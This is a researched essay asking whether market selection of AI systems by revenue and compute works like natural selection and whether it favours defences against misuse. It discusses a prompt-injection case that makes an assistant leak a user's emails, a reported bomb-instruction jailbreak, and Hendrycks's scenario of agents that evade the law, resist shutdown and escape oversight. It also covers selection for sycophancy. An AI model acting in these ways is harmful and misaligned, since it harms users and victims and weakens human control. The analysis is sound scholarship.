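# Selection of deployed AI systems by revenue and computing power: does it resemble reproduction, and does it favour defences against misuse?

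## What selection is, and what keeps an AI system running

An AI system runs only while someone pays for its compute, meaning the chips, energy and running time used to train and operate it. Systems that bring in money tend to stay in service and run in more copies, and developers often build later systems from them. Systems that bring in little tend to disappear. Several researchers have compared this turnover with natural selection, in which living populations change because some members leave more descendants than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), for instance, describes AI systems as replicating through deployment, varying through training and competing for computing resources. If the comparison holds, it matters for safety because selection can spread traits that nobody set out to build, which might include resistance to misuse or the lack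 of it.

### Natural selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). Fitness here means only the rate at which something persists and multiplies. As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change.

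An experiment that Lewontin describes shows how little selection requires. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, which supplied variation, and copies of a mutant molecule carried the same mutation, which is heredity. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical in the mixture, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, ordinary RNA doubles ten times in 41 minutes and the mutant a little over twenty times, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA rises more than a thousandfold. Without the chemical, both types double every minute and the mutant has no advantage. A trait is fit or unfit only in a particular environment, and a "selection pressure"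 is whatever in that environment makes it so.

Lewontin deliberately left scarcity and any specific mechanism of inheritance out of his conditions for selection, and both omissions matter for AI. Offspring may resemble their parents because of genes or culture, so AI models can meet the inheritance condition without genes, provided that later models resemble earlier ones for some reason. Selection can also occur when resources are plentiful. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. Compute is scarce, but a type of AI system could come to dominate by growing faster even if chips were plentiful.

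The conditions form an if-then statement. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter on the philosophy of biology, reads a later version of Lewontin's summary this way and contrasts it with Darwin's, which generalises about actual species. The principle does not show whether a given population meets the conditions. For AI, the online textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures* argues that development is likely to meet them: systems differ because markets demand different things, later generations keep some traits through learning or direct copying, and people copy the models that seem more useful. This argument is plausible, but it is based on how the industry works in general, not on measurement, and it does not specify what the "individuals" are.

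### What "AI system" can mean

People use "AI system" for at least five different things. The narrowest is a file of weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 policy and technical documents for definitions. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they propose that "model" should mean the trained weights and the architecture that specifies how to apply them, and that "system" should mean one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights attached to a finished model) is part of the model, while a database that the model consults while answering is part of the system. A filter that blocks harmful requests can be part of either,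 depending on whether it contains trained weights of its own.

Companies use these words more loosely, and often sell a model bundled with filters and instructions as a "model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. ChatGPT is also the product that customers sign up for.

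An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single set of weights can support many instances at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem in September 2026. Instances of the same model can have different histories, which is why *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance its own identifier, which could link to a record of past incidents.

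The weights are surrounded by a layer of text and software that engineers call scaffolding. It includes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how several companies can add to these instructions. The model's developer might tell it to act as a helpful assistant, and a company that builds on the model then adds that it should provide healthy recipes. Scaffolding also includes tools, memory and planning software, and it can matter as much as the weights. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that better handling of context and retained reasoning raised one model's score on a set of public test puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model itself. A customer who preferred the improved version would have been choosing it for its scaffolding.

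The widest meaning is a lineage, in which later systems inherit weights, data, prompts or training methods from earlier ones. The five differ in what people can do to them.

| Meaning | Copying | Alteration | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, as with any computer file | Further training | The company stops running them, though the file may stay in storage |
| Instance | The company starts another from the same weights | Its conversation and memory change; its weights normally do not | It ends with the session or task |
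| System prompt and tools | Anyone who has the text and code can duplicate them | An engineer can edit them in minutes | The company deletes or replaces them |
| Product | Rivals can imitate it | The company can change the model inside and keep the name | The company withdraws it |
| Lineage | It branches when developers build several successors on one ancestor | Each successor changes it | It ends when nobody builds on it any longer |

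These meanings are easy to confuse, which can lead to wrong conclusions about selection. An instance ending is not a sign of failure, since even the most popular model has instances ending all the time. Retiring a set of weights may not be one either, if its successors keep most of its traits.

How a trait passes on also depends on where it is in the system. Suppose an assistant refuses to write fraudulent emails. If the refusal comes from a filter in the product, it survives when the company swaps in a new model. A refusal trained into the weights will reach the next model only if developers start from those weights or repeat that part of the training.

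### From revenue to compute and back

Four parties help pay for all this. The developer trains the model and designs its successors. The operator runs a system and pays for the compute. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses "deployer" for roughly this role and notes that the deployer need not be the developer. The customer pays the operator. The investor provides money in the hope of later profit. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also operates ChatGPT. A retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's AI is a customer of that company and the operator of the chatbot its shoppers use. The data centre may belong to another firm.

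In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models lead to wider use, wider use brings in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute (Friar, 2026). People make decisions at each step. Customers decide which product to pay for, often without knowing or caring which model it uses. The operator decides how much compute to buy or rent, which models to run on it and how many instances of each to run. The developer decides what to train next and what to carry over from earlier models.

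Some compute therefore runs instances for customers, and some goes into research and training successors, sometimes on different hardware. The second use can be much larger. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. In biological terms, this spending produces both more copies of the current generation and the next generation, and a system could be widely copied without contributing much to its successors.

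The circuit is also looser than its description suggests, because compute need not rise or fall with revenue in the short run. Investors can keep a system running before it earns anything. OpenAI assigns separate roles to product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships, and notes that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it. Contracts can also separate compute from revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to large compute purchases that it cannot cancel, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its customers can leave at any time.

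A more important difference from biology, it seems, is that revenue goes to the company and not to the model that earned it. A bacterium that finds food turns it into more bacteria of the same kind, but a company may spend the income from one model on a quite different design. How much a successful model's successors resemble it depends on what engineers choose to reuse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats fitness as under human control, "at least initially", because people decide which systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow. Lo and Zhao likewise describe people's current influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated.

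### Training is a different process

Training also improves a model through repeated correction, but the usual method differs from evolution because it needs no rival models and nothing reproduces. An algorithm gives one model an example, measures the error in its output, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly. The new weights overwrite the old ones, and the process repeats an enormous number of times.

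Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls this "developmental optimisation", which makes it more like the growth of an animal than the evolution of its species. On this account, selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages. Companies copy some models, modify them, keep them in service or distil them into successors (train a new model on an old one's outputs), and abandon others. Lewontin's conditions then translate fairly directly. Later models must inherit a good deal from earlier ones, whether weights, architecture, data or training recipe; lineages must differ because of inherited changes; and developers must be more likely to build on a lineage the more it succeeds in use.

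Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to go beyond this and borrow the mathematics of evolving populations, including that the tasks stay roughly the same over the period and that a lineage's fitness does not depend on which other lineages are present. Dalla Riva finds these assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. That seems right, because a model that leads the market in January can lose its customers in March without changing, if a competitor releases a better one.

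Selection can also happen without any change to weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which each new generation of agents receives system prompts copied, with variations, from agents that did well. At a real company, selection is hard to detect from the outside because developers also watch what customers like and train the next model accordingly. OpenAI, for example, says that feedback from product use helps to shape its research. If assistants become harder to trick from one year to the next, customers may have abandoned the easily tricked ones, or developers may have trained out the weakness before any customer had a choice. Good evidence of selection among deployed systems would be that variants with and without the trait were in use at the same time, and that the better-defended ones spread because of it.

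### Misuse and defences

Misuse means use of an AI system that harms its operator, its users or third parties, no matter who does it. A shopper harms the operator by talking a retailer's chatbot into granting a refund that the retailer does not owe. A stranger harms a user by hiding instructions in a web page that make the user's assistant, when it reads the page, send the user's private emails to the stranger. Misuse can also harm third parties who have never used an AI system. For example, a swindler may use one to write messages to grandparents in the style of a grandchild who urgently needs money.

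A defence is any feature of the model, or of the service around it, that makes misuse harder or less rewarding. It might be a trained habit of refusing, a filter on incoming text, or a rule that a human employee must approve refunds above a certain sum. The retailer loses money each time its chatbot gives in, so it has a reason to repair or replace the chatbot. The swindler, however, pays for the service and is quite possibly satisfied with it.

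When an AI system gains compute because people pay for what it does, is that close enough to reproduction for the theory of natural selection to apply? And does this kind of selection, so far as it exists, favour systems with defences against misuse?

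## Is gaining compute a form of reproduction?

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that an AI model "reproduces", in a sense, when its customers are happy with it. When a customer prefers an OpenAI model to one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI earns revenue and produces more of what is selling. That choice also helps pay for the infrastructure around the model and may influence other people. Cowen adds that a customer who liked the first model will also buy the next generation.

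Cowen expects this process to favour usefulness and also sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and regards it as fairly benign. Human mating can work out worse. For example, some women may prefer men who sleep around, and if their sons do the same, the women's genes spread even though the men are bad for them. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the AI market except among military buyers, who will pay for models that are good at killing and follow orders. Cowen thinks the danger there lies in the people who give the orders, not in the models, and suggests that a large consumer market might be a useful counterweight. But obedience matters for misuse, because a model that carries out every order from its operator has no defence against an operator who gives harmful ones.

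Cowen leaves open what the parents and offspring are. In Dalla Riva's more explicit account of model lineages, the organism is a trained model with frozen weights, and the population is all existing models and variants. Reproduction means fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose), distillation, or training a next generation. Changes to the architecture, the mix of training data or the later training on human feedback count as mutations. Dalla Riva also likens the spread of techniques between laboratories to bacteria picking up genes from unrelated neighbours.

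This list of ways to reproduce does not include starting more copies of a popular model. Yet under Dalla Riva's conditions for selection, a lineage succeeds if people copy it, keep it in service or use it as the base for further training. Cowen likewise moves within a few sentences from a company producing more of what sells, to a model sustaining itself, to the next generation. Being copied, staying in service and being the base for a new model have different consequences.

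### More copies, longer service and successors

A retailer that likes its chatbot may pay for more instances in the busy season, or keep the same model for three years while its competitors change theirs every six months. Neither decision produces a new kind of chatbot. But if the sales lead the developer to train its next model from the same weights, or with the same data and methods, the chatbot has a successor that resembles it.

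More instances and longer service can only change which existing models are common. If ten chatbots are on sale and customers abandon nine of them, the remaining one is no better defended than it was on the first day. Adaptation accumulates only if successors start from what succeeded and then vary again. Suppose a developer's best chatbot resists 60 percent of attempts to trick it, and each new batch differs from its parent by up to five points in either direction. If the developer always builds on the best of the batch, resistance could reach 65 percent in the next generation and 70 in the one after, until it hits some limit. A developer that instead starts every batch from scratch with the same methods will get a best chatbot that resists about 60 percent of attempts each time, however selective customers are.

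Inheritance is easy to find among published AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studies family trees among two million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and estimates "genetic similarity" by comparing short texts that summarise each model's attributes. These texts only indirectly indicate how a model behaves. The trees also omit unrecorded relationships and the closed commercial models that earn most of the money.

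Whether a trait persists also depends on how the parents' traits are combined. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that a new model gains nothing from having extra parents if it learns from their averaged outputs. Fleeming Jenkin raised the same problem against Darwin in the nineteenth century. If offspring are a blend of their parents, a useful new trait halves in strength each time its bearer mates with an ordinary partner, and it soon vanishes. Keeping each parent's strongest contribution avoids this, and language models merged from specialists in this way outperformed every parent. A developer who distils one well-defended model together with several poorly defended ones by averaging their outputs might therefore lose much of the defence.

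Selection also needs some parents to leave more successors than others. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, illustrates this with metamorphosis. A caterpillar turns into one butterfly, so the change replaces an animal without multiplying it. In a population that only replaces its members, some can do better than others only if the others die out and the population shrinks. Similarly, when an AI company retires each flagship model as the next one arrives, its lineage may change a great deal but does not multiply. By contrast, an open model leaves more successors than its rivals when hundreds of developers fine-tune it instead of them. Lineages that never branch can outgrow one another only by some other measure, and compute is the obvious candidate.

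### Growth and reproduction in plants

Lo and Zhao treat growth in compute as reproduction by defining an instance as a fixed amount of compute, so a lineage with twice the compute has twice the members. Whether growth should count as reproduction is an old problem in botany.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) begins with the everyday idea of reproduction, in which a new individual comes into existence mainly because of particular earlier individuals and is broadly the same kind of thing as they are. In growth, the same individual gets bigger. The difference is obvious in people but not in quaking aspens. Hundreds or thousands of apparently separate trees, scattered over many acres, can all have grown from a single root system that they still share. Botanists call each apparent tree a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet. A grove that adds fifty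 trunks may have had fifty offspring, or it may just have become a larger plant.

Strawberries send out fragile runners that take root and become new plants. Some biologists count this as growth rather than reproduction, because the new plant is genetically almost the same as the old one. The ecologist Daniel Janzen went further with dandelions, which can make seeds without sex. He considered all the dandelions that descend from one fertilised egg to be parts of a single scattered plant, rather like a large tree without a trunk.

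Godfrey-Smith rejects this genetic test because it implies that a bacterium has not reproduced if it divides without mutating, since the new cell is genetically identical. A strain that takes over a dish because it can tolerate a poison would then not be an example of natural selection, which cannot be right. A better test is whether the new units vary, differ in how many further units they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits. If strawberry plants do all this through their runners, they can evolve, whether or not we call the process reproduction.

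AI instances mostly fail this test. When a company starts another thousand instances of a model, it starts them from the same stored weights, not from an instance already running. If a conversation makes one instance more suspicious of refund requests, new instances don't normally inherit that suspicion.

Copying a model's weights is closer to reproduction than gaining compute is. It resembles growing plants from cuttings. Every Red Delicious apple tree descends, through cuttings, from one tree in Iowa. Growers have also propagated Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, this way for hundreds of years. It differs from its close relative Pinot noir because of a mutation in one layer of cells, which makes the plant smaller and the grapes ripen earlier, and each cutting carries the mutation. In the same way, a developer can copy a file of weights, alter it by fine-tuning and let others copy the altered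 version. The copies vary, people build on some much more than on others, and the alterations pass to the next copies, so this is reproduction in the sense that matters for selection.

A file of weights can count as a reproducer even though it cannot copy itself. Viruses cannot copy themselves either, and Godfrey-Smith calls such things "scaffolded reproducers" because they depend on machinery outside themselves. A parent also need not contribute any of its own material. An infected cell makes all the parts of a new retrovirus, and the parent virus supplies only the pattern. Distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs, is similar because the new model need not receive any of the old one's weights. Godfrey-Smith is unsure whether prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, reproduce, because a prion seems to reshape something that already existed. The same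 doubt could apply to training a finished model on a rival's answers.

Language models can also do much of the copying themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that a small model can reproduce itself with heritable variation. However, the experiments were very different from a commercial market. Copying was the only ability under selection, most mutations were lethal, and in one case a sterile replicator that needed almost no resources to run drove its population extinct. The paper describes lineages of language models competing for compute and energy as "still far off".

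Gaining compute is closer to growth than to reproduction. It leads to reproduction when a model's earnings or popularity cause developers to build more successors from it than from its rivals.

### Firms that grow

Growth may be enough for selection of a kind, an idea economists have used for decades. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by the profits they actually make. Loss-making firms disappear, while firms that happen to suit the conditions grow relative to the others and become typical, even if nobody involved understands why. In this account, a firm can succeed without having anything like offspring.

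In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise but no firm changes its workforce or methods. Firms that use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. Something similar could happen with AI even if no developer changed its models. Retailers whose chatbots granted fewer fraudulent refunds would have lower costs and might open more shops, which would make well-defended chatbots more common.

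Alchian's counterpart to heredity is imitation. Firms look for what successful rivals have in common and copy it, often without knowing whether it caused the success. An imperfect copy is sometimes an improvement. AI developers can copy each other too, so a defence may spread from one company's models to another's even if the first company never grows.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million people pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A family of AI models that has lasted for years may have survived by luck, particularly if many others started at the same time.

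Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, turned this idea into simulation models of firms in a market. In their theory, a firm's routines, or settled ways of doing things, act as its genes, and profitable firms expand by investing. According to Andersen and Holm, in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, economists in this tradition have since defined evolution as a change in the average of some characteristic across a population. That average can change because some firms grow faster than others, even if no new firms are created.

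The precedent fits AI companies better than AI models. A firm owns its profits and can use them to expand what it already does, but its owners may take the money out instead of letting it grow. In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) look for ways to measure economic selection when other influences obscure it. A model owns nothing, so it is more like one of the firm's routines, which spreads if the firm grows and keeps using it.

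### The Price equation

If evolution is a change in an average, one can ask how much of the change comes from selection. The population geneticist George Price published a formula for this in 1970:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, such as the percentage of doubtful requests that a family of models refuses. A bar means an average, so $\bar{z}$ is the average refusal rate across families, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in that average from one period to the next. Fitness, $w$, is the factor by which a family grows, and $\bar{w}$ is average fitness. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$, is positive if families that refuse more tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. $\Delta z$ is the successors' refusal rate minus their parents'. $\operatorname{E}$ means the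 average over families, so $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ gives more weight to changes in families that grew more.

*Price's equation made clear* explains that the first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring. Fitness includes survival as well as reproduction. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so an organism without offspring scores 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. For AI systems, extra instances and longer service both count towards $w$, while any systematic difference between a model and its successors goes into $\Delta z$.

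The population need not consist of countable individuals either. In the version in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, each part of the population has a share of the whole, and a share of compute will do. Take two imaginary families of models:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 100 units | 100 units |
| Compute at the end | 150 units | 90 units |
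| Growth factor, $w$ | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Requests refused at the start | 20% | 40% |
| Requests refused after redesign | 35% | 35% |

Each family starts with half the compute, so the average refusal rate is 30 percent and average fitness is 1.2. The covariance is the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the product of the two averages:

$$\frac{1.5 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 40}{2} - 1.2 \times 30 = 33 - 36 = -3$$

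Dividing by 1.2 gives −2.5 percentage points. If successors refuse exactly as often as their parents, the second term is zero, and selection lowers the average from 30 to 27.5 percent.

Now suppose that the developers set both successors to refuse 35 percent. Family A's rate rises by 15 points and family B's falls by 5, so the second term is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 15 + 0.9 \times (-5)}{2 \times 1.2} = +7.5$$

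Selection still contributes −2.5 points, but redesign outweighs it, and the average ends up at 35 percent. Redesign has also stopped selection on this trait, because a difference in refusal rates cannot make one family grow faster than another when both refuse equally often.

Without the redesign, and with the same growth rates, the average would fall to about 25.3 percent after a second period, then gradually approach 20 percent without going below it. Growth alone cannot produce a model that refuses less often than family A already does, because that requires someone to make a new variant.

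Real lineages also have transmission effects. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports a strong drift towards models that list only English, although the models they descend from often list many languages. This may be partly because people who adapt a model for English speakers have little reason to maintain its other languages. If so, the average could change in this way even if English-only models were no more popular than the rest.

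We cannot use the equation to decide whether gaining compute is reproduction. It follows from definitions, so it holds for anything that can be divided into parts and measured twice, including two heaps of gravel of different colours that builders add to at different rates. A negative covariance also does not show that customers dislike refusals. Family A may have grown because it was cheaper, and only happened to have a low refusal rate.

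### Who decides where the compute goes

The operator can reassign the same chips to a different model, so the model that earns the revenue need not be the one that gains compute. This is a serious problem for the analogy with reproduction. Suppose that family A's customers paid for all 240 units in the example, but the operator preferred family B and gave it 150 units, leaving 90 for A. The average refusal rate would then rise to 32.5 percent instead of falling to 27.5, and the selection term would be the same size with the opposite sign.

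Selection does not require organisms to own or earn what sustains them, however. If a farmer sells milk and spends the money on sheep, there will be more sheep. The objection does show that fitness here means receiving compute, which may not follow from earning revenue. Traits that please customers will spread if operators consistently give compute to the models that earn most, but other traits will spread if operators favour models that are cheap to run or that the chief executive likes. Sales figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the market favours a defence, and one also has to find out how operators allocate compute between models.

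Operators also commit to compute before the revenue exists, as Anthropic has done with purchases it cannot cancel. In Alchian's theory, selection works through realised profits, but purchases based on forecasts can also select if the forecasters consistently expect some kinds of model to do better than others. Forecasts may select for different traits than sales do, since investors can see how capable a model is in a demonstration, whereas a defence against refund fraud might take months of use to prove its value. If the forecasts are unrelated to a trait, its covariance with growth will be close to zero, apart from luck. Losses may eventually correct a bad forecast, but investors with enough money can delay this for a long time.

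### Successors that people design

AI models can inherit traits even though engineers design them, because engineers rarely start from nothing. An engineer who keeps a successful model's training recipe and changes one part of it has produced a descendant with a mutation, even if the change adds a feature that none of its ancestors had. The mutation is deliberate, but Lewontin's conditions do not require mutations to be random.

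Dalla Riva argues that deliberate engineering, borrowed architectures and techniques that pass between companies can all speed up the search for models that do well in use, without changing what counts as doing well. The theory no longer holds when engineers change the objective itself. In the example of the two families, a developer who tries several refusal rates and keeps the one that sells best is speeding up selection, while one who picks 35 percent because a regulator or the company's own policy calls for it has changed the objective.

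If a developer repairs a chatbot because customers complained about it, the market has caused the improvement, but the repair appears in the transmission term of the Price equation rather than the selection term. The selection term can therefore be small even when customers strongly influence defences.

### Systems without a drive to survive

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, objects to comparing AI systems with organisms at all. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler points out that every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of ancestors that survived long enough to copy their DNA, so all animal abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select parameters, architectures, training methods and data for how well the resulting systems perform tasks, and no part of this process targets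 a system's own persistence. Copies can start when someone needs them and stop when the work is done, and a single application may use dozens of models that have no lasting identity as a group.

Drexler adds that information moves through AI development in ways that biology does not allow. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, but even a useless intermediate state in training helps determine how to adjust the weights. Laboratories can also adopt each other's inventions within weeks of publication, whereas bats could not copy wings from birds.

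Most of this is an argument against expecting AI systems to want to survive, and it does not rule out selection. Selection can occur without any such desire, as it did when one type of RNA molecule displaced another in Spiegelman's experiment. Drexler accepts that AI is under selection pressure and compares this to the breeding of domestic animals, as does Boudry (2025) in *The Selfish Machine*. Drexler also concedes that behaviour resembling self-preservation can arise in other ways, for instance because language models learn from text by people who want to go on living.

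Drexler and Cowen more or less agree that selection favours AI systems that please people, but they disagree about whether that is reassuring. Cowen calls the pressure relatively benign outside the military. Drexler compares it with social media, where companies chose algorithms that held people's attention, and those algorithms have produced addiction and polarisation while doing what they were selected to do. Both views imply that this pressure is a weak defence against misuse, because a system has to please those who choose it or pay for it, and neither account includes a way for the displeasure of a swindler's victims to affect which models grow.

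## Are commercial choices breeding or natural selection?

Cowen and Drexler expect the market to favour AI systems that please people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, instead expects competition to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and observe few moral limits. Philosophers and biologists have since argued over whether his conclusion follows. Much depends on whether the choices of customers and companies work like natural selection or like dog breeding.

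### How competition could make AI selfish

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also argues that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's attempts to steer that development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes effects, not motives. Behaviour is selfish if it helps something spread its own information, such as genes or weights, at the expense of others. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. The lion need not understand this. In the same sense, Hendrycks says, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument,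 also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones, because people then have less control.

This definition covers much ordinary software. A spreadsheet program that replaces ten bookkeepers, for example, has spread at their expense. Even if selection favours selfish systems in this sense, it may not favour systems that would resist being switched off.

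Hendrycks uses a fictional story to explain how competition might produce the more dangerous kind. Companies give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has every option the law-abiding agent has and more, so it tends to do better, and rivals must adopt similar agents or lose business. Meanwhile, managers who have not had to correct an agent for months or years stop checking its work and give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

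Other traits could spread without anyone wanting them. A company is more likely to shut down a system that is easy to switch off than one its daily operations have come to depend on. A system that only seems useful may also sell as well as a useful one if buyers cannot tell them apart. Later, AI agents start to design their own successors, and people lose influence over what those successors are like.

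The weaker legal limit is the part of the story most relevant to misuse. An agent whose only rule is to avoid getting caught has no defence against an operator who wants to commit fraud, and the profits can pay for more copies of it. But the story assumes that breaking the law is profitable. Under one of Hendrycks's own versions of the rule, the agent risks getting caught only when the fines would not exceed the profits. Larger fines or better policing would therefore change which agents succeed.

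Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, despite its developers' efforts to prevent this. The trend shows that a system can succeed commercially with poor defences, but it does not show that the successful systems were selfish in any worrying sense.

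Customers do sometimes punish poor defences. In another of Hendrycks's examples, people abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer partly because of its reputation for being vulnerable to security threats. Hendrycks accepts that there are economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the desire for performance currently outweighs them.

### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a different sense in each of his two premises. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody is guiding it. AI development involves selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but so does dog breeding, where a person chooses which dogs reproduce. The tendency of unguided selection to produce selfishness therefore need not carry over to guided selection.

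Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between breeding and natural selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions apply either way, but argue that the distinction is crucial to which traits will spread. Many dog breeders have favoured meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. This selection can be as harsh as natural selection, yet it produces nearly the opposite of selfishness.

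Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats pass only in part, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. An animal population that regains control of its own breeding "goes feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they similarly copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time.

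They also don't take "domesticated" to mean "safe". Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Domestication protects people only from harms that the breeder wants to avoid. A swindler who tries five models and keeps paying for the one that writes the most convincing letters is also breeding AI systems, on a small scale.

Between the kennel and the wild there are many intermediate cases. To place AI among them, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which is like a graph with one axis for each of several features of an evolving population. Textbook examples of natural selection lie close together in this space, and more doubtful examples lie further away. The main differences between the textbook examples and commercial AI are these:

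| Feature | Textbook natural selection | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely changes that engineers make with some idea of the effect |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of inherited traits | A small number of parents | Earlier models, but also competitors' products |
| Who does the selecting | Nobody | Companies, customers and regulators, each with their own aims |

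Boudry and Friederich also mention empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear equivalent of birth, as a marginal case of natural selection. A model that gains compute without leaving successors seems to be a similar case.

The first three rows affect how well the mathematics of evolution fits AI, but they have little bearing on whether the traits that spread will be selfish. A habit of deceiving customers does as much harm when a company copies it from a competitor as when a model inherits it. The last row matters most for that question, and Boudry and Friederich also give it the most weight.

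Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Customers who stay with an assistant because it agrees with them may be selecting for flattery in the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich on selfishness and holds that nothing in the selection or training of AI would give it a desire for power. It locates the danger in flattery instead, because people with unrealistic beliefs become more extreme when their AI "conversation partner" confirms those beliefs.

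### Whether competition erodes safety

A market can also produce outcomes that none of its members intended, even if they all plan ahead. Every AI company might prefer a careful industry and still cut corners because it expects the others to. Boudry and Friederich respond that two older technologies, aviation and nuclear power, became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a failure can ruin them. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards rose, although critics had predicted that competition between providers would lower them, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it generates.

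These examples give only limited support to the idea that markets will produce defences against misuse. Airline passengers have good reason to care about safety because they are on board when something goes wrong. When a swindler rents an AI system, someone else loses the money. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because an accident can harm people who never bought electricity from the plant, but regulation matters a great deal in that industry. Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion depend on customers' preferences, strict regulation and liability laws. Competition seems likely to improve defences when the buyer suffers from the misuse or the law makes the seller pay for it.

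Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand much less about how a model produces its results. For most of history, plant breeders likewise knew nothing of the chemistry of inheritance, and sometimes a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active. Boudry and Friederich use this to show that breeders can select without understanding what they breed, and that their ignorance does not make the results selfish. The example also shows that a breeder can produce something harmful by accident.

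### Breeding for intelligence

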